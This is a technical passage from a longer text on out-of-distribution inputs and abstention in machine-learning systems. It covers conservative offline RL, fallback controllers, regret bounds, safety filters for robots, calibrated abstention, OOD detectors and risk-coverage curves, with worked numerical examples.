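A low default can also hide a good action. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises a policy's estimated reward minus a penalty for differing from the recorded behaviour. For a single decision between two actions, suppose that the better one earns $\Delta$ more and makes up a share $\rho$ of the log. If the policy chooses it with probability $p$, the quantity to maximise is, up to a constant,

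$$p\Delta - \alpha\left(\frac{p^2}{\rho} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-\rho} - 1\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \rho + \frac{\rho(1-\rho)\Delta}{2\alpha}$$

with a maximum of 1. The table uses $\Delta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| Share of the log with the better action | Probability that the policy takes it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0% | 0% |

The policy never learns a better action that is missing from the log. It also rarely takes one that appears there only occasionally, even if the recorded rewards show that it is better. This may help explain why CQL performed worse in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as random behaviour replaced expert behaviour in the log. In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) criticise conservative value estimates for undervaluing rare actions with high returns. Their alternative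 trains the policy to imitate the variety of recorded actions while improving its average result in the worst cases.

Too much caution can also hurt language models. PET's win rate was lower with a KL penalty than without one. The policy trained without the penalty had moved about ten times as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, so the penalty had excluded good summaries because they were unusual.

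Lowering $\alpha$ makes the policy take rare actions more often, but it weakens the protection against overestimates. If a designer can test some of those actions safely, collecting more examples of them is a better solution. In the two-action case, raising the better action's share of the log from 1% to 10% raises its probability from 6% to 55% with the same penalty.

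## Repeated decisions and the cost of holding back

A system that acts many times can collect its own training examples, but only of the actions it takes. If a self-driving car doesn't drive whenever there is snow, it collects no data on how well it would have driven. The ten-class image task doesn't have this problem, because someone has already labelled every training picture.

Abstaining can also change what happens next. A robot arm that freezes in front of an unfamiliar object still faces the same object a second later, so it freezes again. Holding back can also be dangerous. Suppose a car that stops in a motorway lane has a 1% chance of being hit each second. Its chance of being hit within a minute is about 45%, so a designer can't assign stopping a payoff of 0.

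### What a fallback action must satisfy

Before a designer makes an action the safe default, they should check that it:

- is still possible by the time the system notices that something is wrong
- stays safe for as long as the system may have to continue it
- doesn't depend on the part that has failed, such as a camera or a learned prediction
- leads back to normal operation, or to someone who can help
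- has a known cost, including the cost of delay.

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) simulates a car approaching a pedestrian. The car's normal controller uses several networks to predict where the pedestrian will walk. The fallback ignores those predictions and keeps the car clear of everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed, so it works even if the pedestrian runs straight at the car.

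A car that always used this fallback never hit the pedestrian, but it consistently failed to reach its destination. A car that switched to the fallback only when the networks disagreed strongly also avoided every collision, and it got past normally behaving pedestrians in 60% of runs. A car with no fallback got past them in 70% of runs, but it hit pedestrians who ran at it.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. In a test with a larger prediction model, Contreras and colleagues set the detector to raise a false alarm on about 4% of individual data points, and it flagged 13.9% of ordinary pedestrian trajectories at least once. With 20 independent checks per run, a 4% false-alarm rate per check would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of runs. The designer should therefore choose the false-alarm rate for a whole run.

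*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) tested a fallback on a real four-legged robot that had learned to navigate by imitation. When its images look unfamiliar, the robot turns away from the unfamiliar part or retraces its recent movements. If several attempts fail, it stops and asks for help. The table compares this fallback with one that chose corrective movements at random, with 20 trials per problem.

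| Problem | Right response | Handled correctly | With random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras go black | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
| Blocked path with a way out | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Recover | 85% | 55% |

Both versions detected the problems equally often, so the difference came from what they did afterwards. Retracing also requires that the path behind the robot is still clear, and asking for help requires that someone is there.

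### Abstaining or committing without help

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that cannot ask for help. In each of $T$ rounds, it receives an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It can abstain for a reward of 0 or *commit*, meaning follow a policy it has already learned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The system observes the reward with some noise if it commits, but if it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

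The distance from the origin, $\|x\|$, represents how OOD an input is. Committing has a positive reward at the origin, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. One possible reward function is

$$r(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$$

With $L = 0.1$, this is 0 at a distance of 10 and −4 at a distance of 50. But the reward could also be 1 everywhere, and the system starts without information about which is true.

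*Regret* is the total reward of the best possible choices minus the total reward of the system's choices. Liaw and Plaut want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average regret per round approaches zero.

Their first result is that a system that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, and the reward is $1 - L\|x\|$. Abstaining would have earned 0, so the expected regret of the first round is at least

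$$E[0 - (1 - L\|x\|)] = L\,E\|x\| - 1 = \infty$$

Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once therefore fail here, and waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commit doesn't help. The proof doesn't apply to photographs, though, because the limit on pixel brightness keeps the average distance finite. The first commit then has a finite expected loss, which may still be unacceptable.

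The second result is that no system can guarantee slow-growing regret if every input is far away. Suppose all inputs are at distance $T$, and the reward is equally likely to be 1 everywhere or $1 - L\|x\|$. A system that never commits misses $T$ points if the reward is 1, so its average regret is $T/2$. A system that commits must do so the first time without knowing the reward function, so with probability one half it loses $LT - 1$ points. Its average regret is therefore at least $(LT-1)/2$. Both regrets grow linearly with $T$.

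The proof doesn't support Liaw and Plaut's conclusion that always abstaining is the best strategy in this situation. With $L = 0.1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, committing once loses at most 99 points and, unless the noise is very large, reveals the reward function, while never committing can miss 1,000 points. In the proof's example, committing once is better whenever $L$ is below about 1. A designer might still refuse to commit, because regret counts one loss of 99 the same as 99 losses of 1, and a single crash may be worse than many small losses with the same total.

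### Learning inside a trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm limits how far from the origin the system may experiment:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, the *trusted region*, and divide it into cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. Abstain on every input outside the region.
3. Inside it, commit and record the average reward for each cube.
4. Stop committing in a cube once its average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the cube could explain it.

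The system is cautious about distant inputs but optimistic about near ones, since it commits at least once in every cube it encounters. For $T = 500{,}000$, the radius is about 13, so with $L = 0.1$ a commit inside the region can't lose much more than 1.3 points, apart from noise. Unless $T$ is above about $5 \times 10^{21}$, the system never commits at a distance of 50, even if the reward there is 1.

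If $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, the expected regret is at most of order

$$(L + \sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr(\|x\| \ge \ln T)$$

The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers good opportunities missed outside it. For any fixed distribution, the probability that an input falls outside the region approaches zero as $T$ grows, so the average regret per round also approaches zero.

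The number of rounds needed to reach a low average loss grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term gives an average loss per round of $T^{-1/(n+2)}$. Reducing this to 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds for one dimension, $10^{12}$ for ten, and $10^{3074}$ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

For $T = 500{,}000$, the region contains about 2,000 cubes in one dimension and about $2 \times 10^{16}$ in ten. If the inputs were spread throughout the ten-dimensional region, a new input would hardly ever fall in the same cube as an earlier one, so the system would commit almost every time.

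A designer could reduce the number of dimensions by using a few of a network's features rather than the raw input. But unfamiliar inputs often have small feature norms, so they would lie close to the origin and the algorithm would treat them as the most familiar. The designer would have to measure distance from typical training features instead.

Liaw and Plaut simulated the cautious algorithm only in one dimension. The inputs came from either a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, in which very distant inputs are much more common. The reward was either 1 everywhere or $1 - |x|$. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations, while a standard algorithm that explored without regard to distance did well in three but very badly with Cauchy inputs and the reward $1 - |x|$.

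Unnecessary caution still loses reward. About 5% of inputs from the Cauchy distribution fall outside the trusted region for $T = 500{,}000$. If the reward is 1 everywhere, the system misses about 24,000 points of reward by abstaining on these inputs.

The model accounts for the lack of feedback after abstaining, but not for the other two problems with repeated decisions. Its inputs are independent, so abstaining never affects the next input, and abstaining always earns 0. The system would need a different model for the motorway. The designer must also know $L$ and the noise level in advance.

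### Whether agents revert to a cautious action

Kang and colleagues measured reversion in networks that make single predictions. A brief literature search found no study that tested for reversion to a constant action in agents trained by imitation or by policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly to raise the reward.

Even if they do, the constant action may not be safe. For an imitation policy trained with squared error, the OCS is the average demonstrated action. A car that learned from motorway driving would revert to driving roughly straight ahead at motorway speed. A robot arm might revert to moving down a centimetre at each step, which is harmless once but pushes the gripper into the table after 30 steps.

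The nearest observation is in *Improving Robustness to Out-of-Distribution States in Imitation Learning* (2025), which describes an imitation policy that often gets stuck oscillating after the robot arm fails to grasp a drawer handle. The oscillation is neither a constant action nor a safe stop.

A designer can instead build the response to unfamiliar states into the policy. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) restricts a policy so that its trajectories converge after a disturbance, whatever weights it learns. If the distance between two trajectories halves every second, a 20-centimetre knock leaves a difference of 2.5 centimetres after three seconds. Convergence doesn't guarantee safety, because an obstacle may be in the way.

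*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) provides a more direct test for agents that predict rewards. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with eleven actions, one for naming each digit and one for asking for help. Naming the right digit earned 1, naming a wrong one earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. The OCS is 0.1 for each digit and 0.25 for help, so a network that reverted fully to the OCS would ask for help. When shown pictures of clothing, a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time.

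The network may still have reverted partway. Suppose its prediction for one digit starts at 1 and mixes linearly with the OCS. It drops below 0.25 only when the OCS has a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.22 in the ten-class task with a penalty of 4 for errors. A network could revert most of the way and still name a digit. A higher penalty for errors would have made this an easier test, but a designer relying on reversion with these payoffs would have got almost no caution.

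Mohammedalamen and colleagues achieved much more caution with an ensemble of 2,000 networks. To train their most cautious policy, they repeatedly sampled 20 of the networks and improved the policy's reward under the one that predicted the lowest reward. All the networks predict that asking for help earns 0.25, but their predictions differ on which digit a shoe is. When the researchers optimised the policy separately for each picture, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of handwritten letters, but on only 2% of familiar digits.

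The policy optimised for the average reward over all the clothing pictures together chose the "ask for help" action on only 29% of them. A network that predicts lower rewards than the others for one picture may predict higher rewards for another, so averaging over pictures hides some of the disagreement between networks.

The ensemble can also help when the OCS doesn't favour any action. In another task, there is no help option, and naming digit $a$ earns $a + 1$ if right and $-(a+2)/9$ if wrong. The average reward is

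$$0.1(a+1) - 0.9 \times \frac{a+2}{9} = -0.1$$

for every digit. Full reversion would produce a ten-way tie, although a mistake loses 0.22 points for action 0 and 1.22 for action 9. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that their ensemble policies behaved cautiously in this task too, and in a simple driving simulation that required planning ahead.

### Robots that stall

Repeated decisions also have an advantage, because a robot can compare what it expected with what happened. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this comparison in robots with a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A safety filter scores the predicted state. If the score is too low, a separate safety policy replaces the planned action.

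Their filter measures the distance between each predicted state and the state inferred from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the new prediction and takes the lowest safety score it can find within that radius. When the world model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. An earlier filter, UNISafe, treats OOD states as unsafe and identifies them by disagreement within an ensemble.

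In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's predictions were wrong but agreed, so UNISafe didn't react and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter responded to the prediction error and steered away. A built-in default might also have failed, because a single picture may not show that a car is moving faster than expected.

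The other simulation used a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures. When a changed time step or delayed images made the model's errors worse, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. It classified so many states as OOD that the safety policy kept taking over, and the robot stalled.

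Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate under these shifts because it let the safety policy move the arm away from the vase and then returned control to the normal policy. It also left more tasks unfinished than before the shifts, because the normal policy had never learned to continue from the positions where the safety policy left the arm. A designer should include such positions in the normal policy's training data.

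They also tested the filters on a real robot arm by replaying recorded movements in which it tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier one. These replays couldn't test for stalling, because the planned movements were fixed in advance.

The new filter usually becomes more cautious only after the world model makes an error. Starting with the largest permitted radius gives some protection early on, but a sudden change later could cause an accident before the filter responds. In Liaw and Plaut's model, by contrast, the system never tries a distant input to see what happens.

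### Calibrating when a robot abstains

Another approach is to train a predictor of unsafe actions and calibrate its threshold. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model proposes several movements, and a scoring function picks one. A small network then estimates the probability that this movement would exceed a force limit for the task, and the robot abstains if the estimate is above the threshold.

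On ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, the robot exceeded the force limit in 8.6% of decisions without abstention. With a target of 5%, BOKBO reduced this to 3.1% of executed movements at 80% coverage. When the researchers generated the proposed movements by adding random noise, disagreement among them was useless as a warning because it had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with unsafe force.

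The guarantee is weaker than Singh and colleagues claim. Their theorem limits the share of executed movements that are unsafe, but their calibration formula only limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If that limit is 5% and the system executes 80% of its decisions, up to 6.25% of executed movements could be unsafe. If it executes 20%, up to 25% could be unsafe.

They also trained the predictor on seven of the tasks and tested it on the other three.

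| New task | Median share of executed movements that were unsafe | Data splits reported as meeting the 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | 5.2% | 74% |
| Milk | 5.7% | 71% |
| Ketchup | 9.4% | 42% |

Singh and colleagues count the bound as holding for tomato sauce and milk, although both medians are above 5%. The two columns also seem inconsistent, since a median above 5% means at most half of the splits can have met the target. At best, the bound held on two of the three new tasks.

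In another test, the proposed movements had more noise added to them than the calibration data contained. The unsafe share rose from 2.7% to 8.7%. Coverage also rose, from 78% to 84%, which means the robot abstained less often, although it should have done so more often.

The OCS shows why reversion might not prevent this. During training, Singh and colleagues gave unsafe examples about 12 times the weight of safe ones. With 8.6% of examples unsafe, the best constant estimate is

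$$\frac{12 \times 0.086}{12 \times 0.086 + 0.914} \approx 0.53$$

One version used a separate threshold for each task, 0.041 for ketchup and 0.78 for cream cheese. If these are probabilities, a predictor that had fully reverted would make the robot abstain on the ketchup task but go ahead on the cream cheese task.

All the BOKBO experiments were in simulation. Singh and colleagues also leave the fallback policy to future work, but a robot that abstains halfway through lifting a bottle still needs a safe way to put it down.

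## Inputs on which the fallback fails

The fallback works only if the signal from an unfamiliar input fades inside the network and the constant that remains leads to a safe action. The table lists five causes of failure and how each appears in the pre-deployment check, which plots the distance between predictions and the optimal constant solution (OCS) against the strength of a shift.

| Cause | Sign in the check |
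|---|---|
| An input built to excite learned features | The distance rises, but only if the test includes such inputs |
| Noise that resembles a learned cue | The distance rises for one kind of noise and falls for others |
| A new object made of familiar parts, or a slight shift | The distance is about the same as for familiar inputs, and the system gives wrong answers |
| A value beyond the training range | The distance stops falling, and the action stays as it was at the edge of the range |
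| A default that has stopped being safe | None, unless the designer repeats the check with current class frequencies and payoffs |

### Inputs built to excite learned features

An *adversarial* image is one altered, usually slightly, to change a network's output. Kang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on such images. The altered images were more OOD than the original digits, but the classifier's predictions on them were farther from the OCS and their feature norms were larger at every layer. This may be because the alterations align the features with the network's weights, whereas random noise makes them less aligned.

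The fallback does not protect against an attacker, who can alter an image of a new object to make it look familiar. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied this attack and its reverse, which makes familiar objects look new. They found it easier to raise a classifier's highest logit than to lower it, as Dietterich and Guyer had predicted. Raising the logit of any one class is enough to make a new object look familiar, but making a familiar object look new may require lowering the logits of several classes. The experiments used one dataset and one small network.

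When Enevoldsen and colleagues raised the logits of familiar and new images alike, the AUROC fell only moderately, because the order of the scores mostly stayed the same. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but new objects can score above a fixed threshold that they used to fall below. The designer should therefore count wrong answers at the threshold the system will use.

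An attacker may also want the system to abstain, in order to deny service or flood human reviewers with cases. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls this an under-confidence attack. A higher penalty for errors, $c$, makes this attack easier. Suppose a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. With $c = 4$, the system abstains when the odds drop below 4 to 1, so the attacker must reduce them by a factor of about 25. With $c = 19$, a factor of about 5 is enough.

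*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how outsiders could tamper with training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback. It also describes how a model's owner could lower the model's confidence on chosen inputs to refuse service to certain people. An auditor could look for this second kind of misuse by comparing confidence with accuracy in each group. If the model's labels for one group have an average confidence of 60% but 95% of them are right, the uncertainty isn't genuine.

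Most defences deal only with wrong answers. *Playing it Safe* (2019) trains a classifier to abstain under attack, penalising abstention on natural inputs but not on adversarial ones, so an attacker who wants abstentions can still get them. *ATRO* (2020) also combines adversarial training with an option to reject. It reports fewer errors but does not guarantee that the classifier will reject every attack. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) gives a proof that this kind of robustness trades off against ordinary performance, whatever method decides when to abstain.

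A separate detector that relies on the same features may be vulnerable to the same attack. Where someone has a motive to attack the system, the designer needs evidence that is harder to alter, such as readings from a second kind of sensor or a person's judgement. Limiting how many cases one source can send to reviewers would reduce the disruption when attackers force the model to abstain.

### Noise that resembles a learned cue

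Kang and colleagues found their other exception in the networks that estimate age from faces. Blur moved the predictions towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which scatters speckles over the picture, moved them away. Feature norms in the layer they examined fell with more blur. With more impulse noise, those norms rose, and so did the predicted ages.

They hypothesize that the networks had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A simple test would be to add speckle to the skin in some pictures and to the background in others. If the hypothesis is right, speckle on the skin should raise the predicted age much more.

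The distance to the OCS can grow even when the network becomes less confident. Suppose the OCS is an age of 40 with a standard deviation of 16, and the prediction for a clear face is 40 with a standard deviation of 5. The KL divergence from the OCS is 0.71. If speckle changes the prediction to 70 with a standard deviation of 10, the divergence rises to 1.92, although the predicted standard deviation has doubled. Kang and colleagues don't report how the standard deviation changed under speckle, so the designer should plot it separately from the predicted age.

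One remedy is to add speckled photos of faces to the training data, with either the true ages or a large standard deviation as the target. This may not protect against other textures, such as rain on the lens, since networks can memorise one noise pattern. For faulty cameras, a separate detector is better because it can count isolated extreme pixels without being trained on faces. The detector won't help if the misleading texture is on the face itself, as with stage make-up.

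*ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset for testing OOD detection, includes artificial inputs that imitate camera failures, data corruption and transmission errors, with 500 examples of each type. A designer could build a similar set for the pre-deployment check.

### New objects made of familiar parts

A new object may have most of the features of a familiar class. A classifier can then mistake it for that class with high confidence, an error that Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

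Researchers call such inputs *near-OOD* and very different ones *far-OOD*. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* gives the following AUROCs for using an ordinary classifier's highest class probability to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

| Training data | Basis for the near/far split | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Content | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Content | 0.803 | 0.778 |
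| ImageNet, 200 classes | Difficulty | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Difficulty | 0.760 | 0.852 |

The gaps for ImageNet are large partly because the benchmark puts a test set in the near group if detectors do badly on it. For CIFAR, where the split is based on what the pictures show, the gap is small, and for CIFAR-100 it is reversed. A designer therefore can't rely on intuition to predict which new objects will fool a network.

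Newer detectors still have trouble with near-OOD inputs. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detectors on ImageNet classifiers. For a vision transformer, MDS++ had the fewest false alarms. With its threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pictures, it wrongly flagged 25% of familiar pictures in the far-OOD test and 66% in the near-OOD test. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which is built on a vision-language model, had an AUROC of 0.967 for pictures of textures but 0.842 for NINCO, one of the near-OOD sets.

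Shin and Kim attribute the difference to features typical of the predicted class. Near-OOD inputs activate these features about as much as familiar inputs do, while far-OOD inputs mostly don't activate them. If this is right, the signal doesn't fade on near-OOD inputs, so the network won't revert to its OCS, however carefully the designer chose it.

The proposed remedy detects unusual combinations of these features. For each class, it selects the 16 most active feature directions and measures how far an input is from the class average along them, relative to the usual variation. Suppose there are only two features, both with an average strength of 5, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. An input with strengths of 6 and 5 is ordinary, but one with strengths of 5 and 6 is five standard deviations from the average. The feature norm is the same for both inputs, so it can't distinguish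 them.

Adding this measurement improved the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on all seven networks, but the strongest detectors gained little. For MDS++ on the vision transformer, near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.811 and far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.923. When set to catch 95% of near-OOD pictures, the improved detector still flagged 64% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 pictures showed new objects, reviewers would have to look at about 6,300 familiar pictures to find 95 of the 100 new ones.

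*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes another detector, which uses information that the output layer discards. Training gives small weights to some features that could help reveal a new class. The detector combines the features before and after this weighting, and it outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of network. Detectors may also need tuning for a new use. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that most detectors were developed on natural photographs, and it searches again for good settings on each benchmark.

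Training on outliers also helps CIFAR-100 classifiers, as it did the CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, outlier exposure raised their near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883. The task was probably easier because the training outliers came from the same source as one of the near-OOD test sets, though from different classes. With 200 ImageNet classes, near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.833 to 0.848, and far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.890. The benchmark has no result for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, partly because suitable outliers are hard to find.

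The pre-deployment check should include near-OOD inputs from the system's own field. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), the usual tests for CIFAR classifiers mostly use far-OOD inputs, such as pictures of bedrooms and towers, but near-OOD classes are more relevant to safety. A home-made test can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on a document benchmark whose "new" examples had leaked into the data used to fit the detector. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs found no such leak.

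If confusing two lookalikes could do serious harm, as with edible and poisonous mushrooms, neither a built-in default nor a current detector is enough. An expert should confirm the answer, even when the system's confidence is high.

### Slight shifts that cause wrong answers

A familiar object in a slightly unfamiliar form can cause the same failure, but here an alarm for every shift would be excessive because many shifts do no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect only the harmful ones. They work with prior-fitted networks, which receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their monitor works as follows:

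1. Set aside some familiar rows with known labels.
2. Briefly fine-tune the network's output part to label these rows correctly while contradicting its own first predictions on a batch of new rows.
3. Measure the loss on the familiar rows. If the new rows are also familiar, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If they are unfamiliar, there is less conflict and the loss falls.
4. Raise an alarm if the loss is lower than almost all losses from earlier familiar batches.

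The monitor matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However, the proof that the loss falls covers only very large shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. Even so, direct measurements showed a weaker conflict for shifted data on nine of the ten. The monitor also needs a whole batch of inputs, so it can't stop an individual wrong answer.

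### Values beyond the training range

An input may contain a familiar feature at a strength that never occurred in training. A forum comment, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, suggests that a model may then keep behaving as it did at the edge of its training data. This is speculation, and the comment cites no experiment for it.

Suppose a network predicts a car's braking distance and its training data cover speeds evenly from 0 to 120 km/h. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the true distance at 200 km/h is 220 metres. The table shows what the network would predict under three kinds of extrapolation.

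| Behaviour beyond 120 km/h | Predicted distance at 200 km/h |
|---|---|
| Reverts to the OCS for squared error | 26 m |
| Acts as at the edge of the range | 79 m |
| Continues in a straight line | 185 m |

All three predictions are too short, and the OCS is the worst. Rocha and colleagues also make the general point that neither extending the last straight piece nor returning to the average reproduces the true rule.

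For quantities with a known meaning, the simplest remedy is a separate range check. For example, the system can record the lowest and highest speeds in the training data and switch to a different controller when the speed is outside that range. This doesn't catch a wrong value that looks normal. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. The system would then read a mild 20 °C as 20 °F, which is below freezing but well within the usual range.

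Range checks also miss unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values, which the forum comment calls "inner OOD". A temperature of 30 °C and a snow-covered road may each be common in the training data but never occur together. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples could catch such combinations. Checking them by hand soon becomes impractical, since 100 sensors form 4,950 pairs.

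### Defaults that have stopped being safe

A network's fallback depends on the labels and payoffs it was trained on, and it stays the same if those later change. Suppose a network trained with Gaussian negative log-likelihood predicts how long an ambulance will take, and its OCS is 8 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, so that two standard deviations either side cover roughly 2 to 14 minutes. If a bridge closes and the average journey rises to 15 minutes, the fallback range no longer includes even an average journey.

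Retraining on recent data updates the fallback but can also make it unsafe. With an error penalty of 4, the system falls back to abstaining only if no class makes up more than 80% of the training data. If the share of one class has risen from 70% to 85%, the retrained system answers with that class by default instead. This can happen even when the loss is unchanged, so the designer should recompute the OCS before every retraining.

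The payoff for abstaining can change as well. It may drop from 0 to −2 when the wait for a person to look at each case grows from under a minute to three days. If the system would label a blurred picture correctly 70% of the time and answering earns −0.5 on average, answering is now the better choice, but a system using a reward predictor trained on the old payoffs would still abstain. The designer can fix this without retraining by replacing the predicted 0 with −2 in the decision rule.

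To detect changes in class frequencies, someone has to label a random sample of recent inputs, including those on which the system abstained. If a class's true share is near 80%, an estimate from 100 labelled inputs has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a rise from 70% to 85%, but not from 79% to 81%.

Hodge and colleagues recommend planning in advance how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the problem. A detector can raise the alert if the inputs have changed, but not if only the payoffs have. For example, a longer queue for human review doesn't change the images. The people who run the service have to report such changes to whoever maintains the model.

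## Measuring what caution costs on familiar inputs

A system that abstains on every input makes no mistakes, so its error rate means little without its coverage. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the two against each other. To draw one from a labelled test set, the designer:

1. records the system's confidence in its best label for each input, and whether that label is right
2. sorts the inputs from most to least confident
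3. goes down the list and, after each input, plots the share of the test set covered so far (coverage) against the share of those answers that are wrong (risk).

For a network that predicts rewards, the confidence is the highest reward it predicts for any label. At the right end of the curve, where the system answers everything, the risk is its ordinary error rate. Points further left correspond to stricter thresholds.

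The perfect ordering that Rabanser and Papernot use as a benchmark gives an ideal curve of risk against coverage. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the ideal risk is zero up to a coverage of $a$ and $1 - a/\phi$ at any higher coverage $\phi$. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy could avoid every mistake by abstaining on 5% of inputs, if it could identify the inputs it would get wrong.

With payoffs of 1, $-c$ and 0, the average reward at a point with coverage $\phi$ and risk $R$ is

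$$\phi\,[1 - (1+c)R]$$

By Chow's rule, the designer should lower the threshold only while the error rate among the newly answered inputs stays below $1/(1+c)$, which is 20% when $c = 4$. The risk on the curve is an average over all answers, so it can stay low even when the new answers exceed this limit. Suppose raising coverage from 80% to 90% raises wrong answers from 1% to 4% of all inputs. The risk is only 4.4%, but 30% of the new answers are wrong, so answering them lowers the score.

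Papers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports this area together with the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The area includes thresholds that nobody would use. Rabanser and Papernot also mention an earlier finding that area measures give better scores to models that are already accurate without abstaining. A designer who knows the payoffs learns more from the reward at the threshold the system will use.

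### Separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which deals with language models that choose between options, defines risk and coverage separately for each distribution of inputs. Each threshold therefore gives one point on the familiar curve and another on the unfamiliar curve, usually at very different coverages, and the designer should mark both. Comparing two systems at 80% coverage on unfamiliar inputs alone would be misleading, because both would have to answer inputs that a cautious system would decline.

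A single curve for all inputs can hide most of the problem. In this invented example, model A always answers and model B sometimes abstains. The table gives results per 100 inputs of each kind.

| Model and inputs | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| A, unfamiliar | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| B, familiar | 84 | 1 | 15 | 1.2% |
| B, unfamiliar | 12 | 8 | 80 | 40% |

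If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, B has an overall risk of 2.2% at 78.5% coverage. 40% of its answers on unfamiliar inputs are wrong, but the low overall risk makes it look safe.

### When caution has a cost at all

The error cost $c$ determines whether B loses any reward on familiar inputs. The next table gives the average rewards and the share of unfamiliar inputs above which B earns more overall.

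| Error cost $c$ | A, familiar | B, familiar | A, unfamiliar | B, unfamiliar | B is better when the unfamiliar share is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.10 | 0.08 | never |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.04 | above 23% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.80 | −0.04 | above 4% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −2.00 | −0.20 | any |

For $c = 1$, B scores 0.07 points lower than the other model per familiar input and 0.24 higher per unfamiliar one, so the two models tie when the unfamiliar share is $0.07/(0.07 + 0.24)$, or about 23%. For $c = 4$, B scores higher on both kinds of input.

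Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. On familiar inputs, B has 11 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher when $c$ exceeds $11/4 = 2.75$. On unfamiliar inputs, it has 28 fewer right answers and 52 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher when $c$ exceeds about 0.54. Only when $c$ is between these two values does the share of unfamiliar inputs determine whether B scores higher overall.

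B isn't cautious enough for $c = 4$, though. It loses 0.20 points per unfamiliar input, while a system that abstained on all of them would lose nothing.

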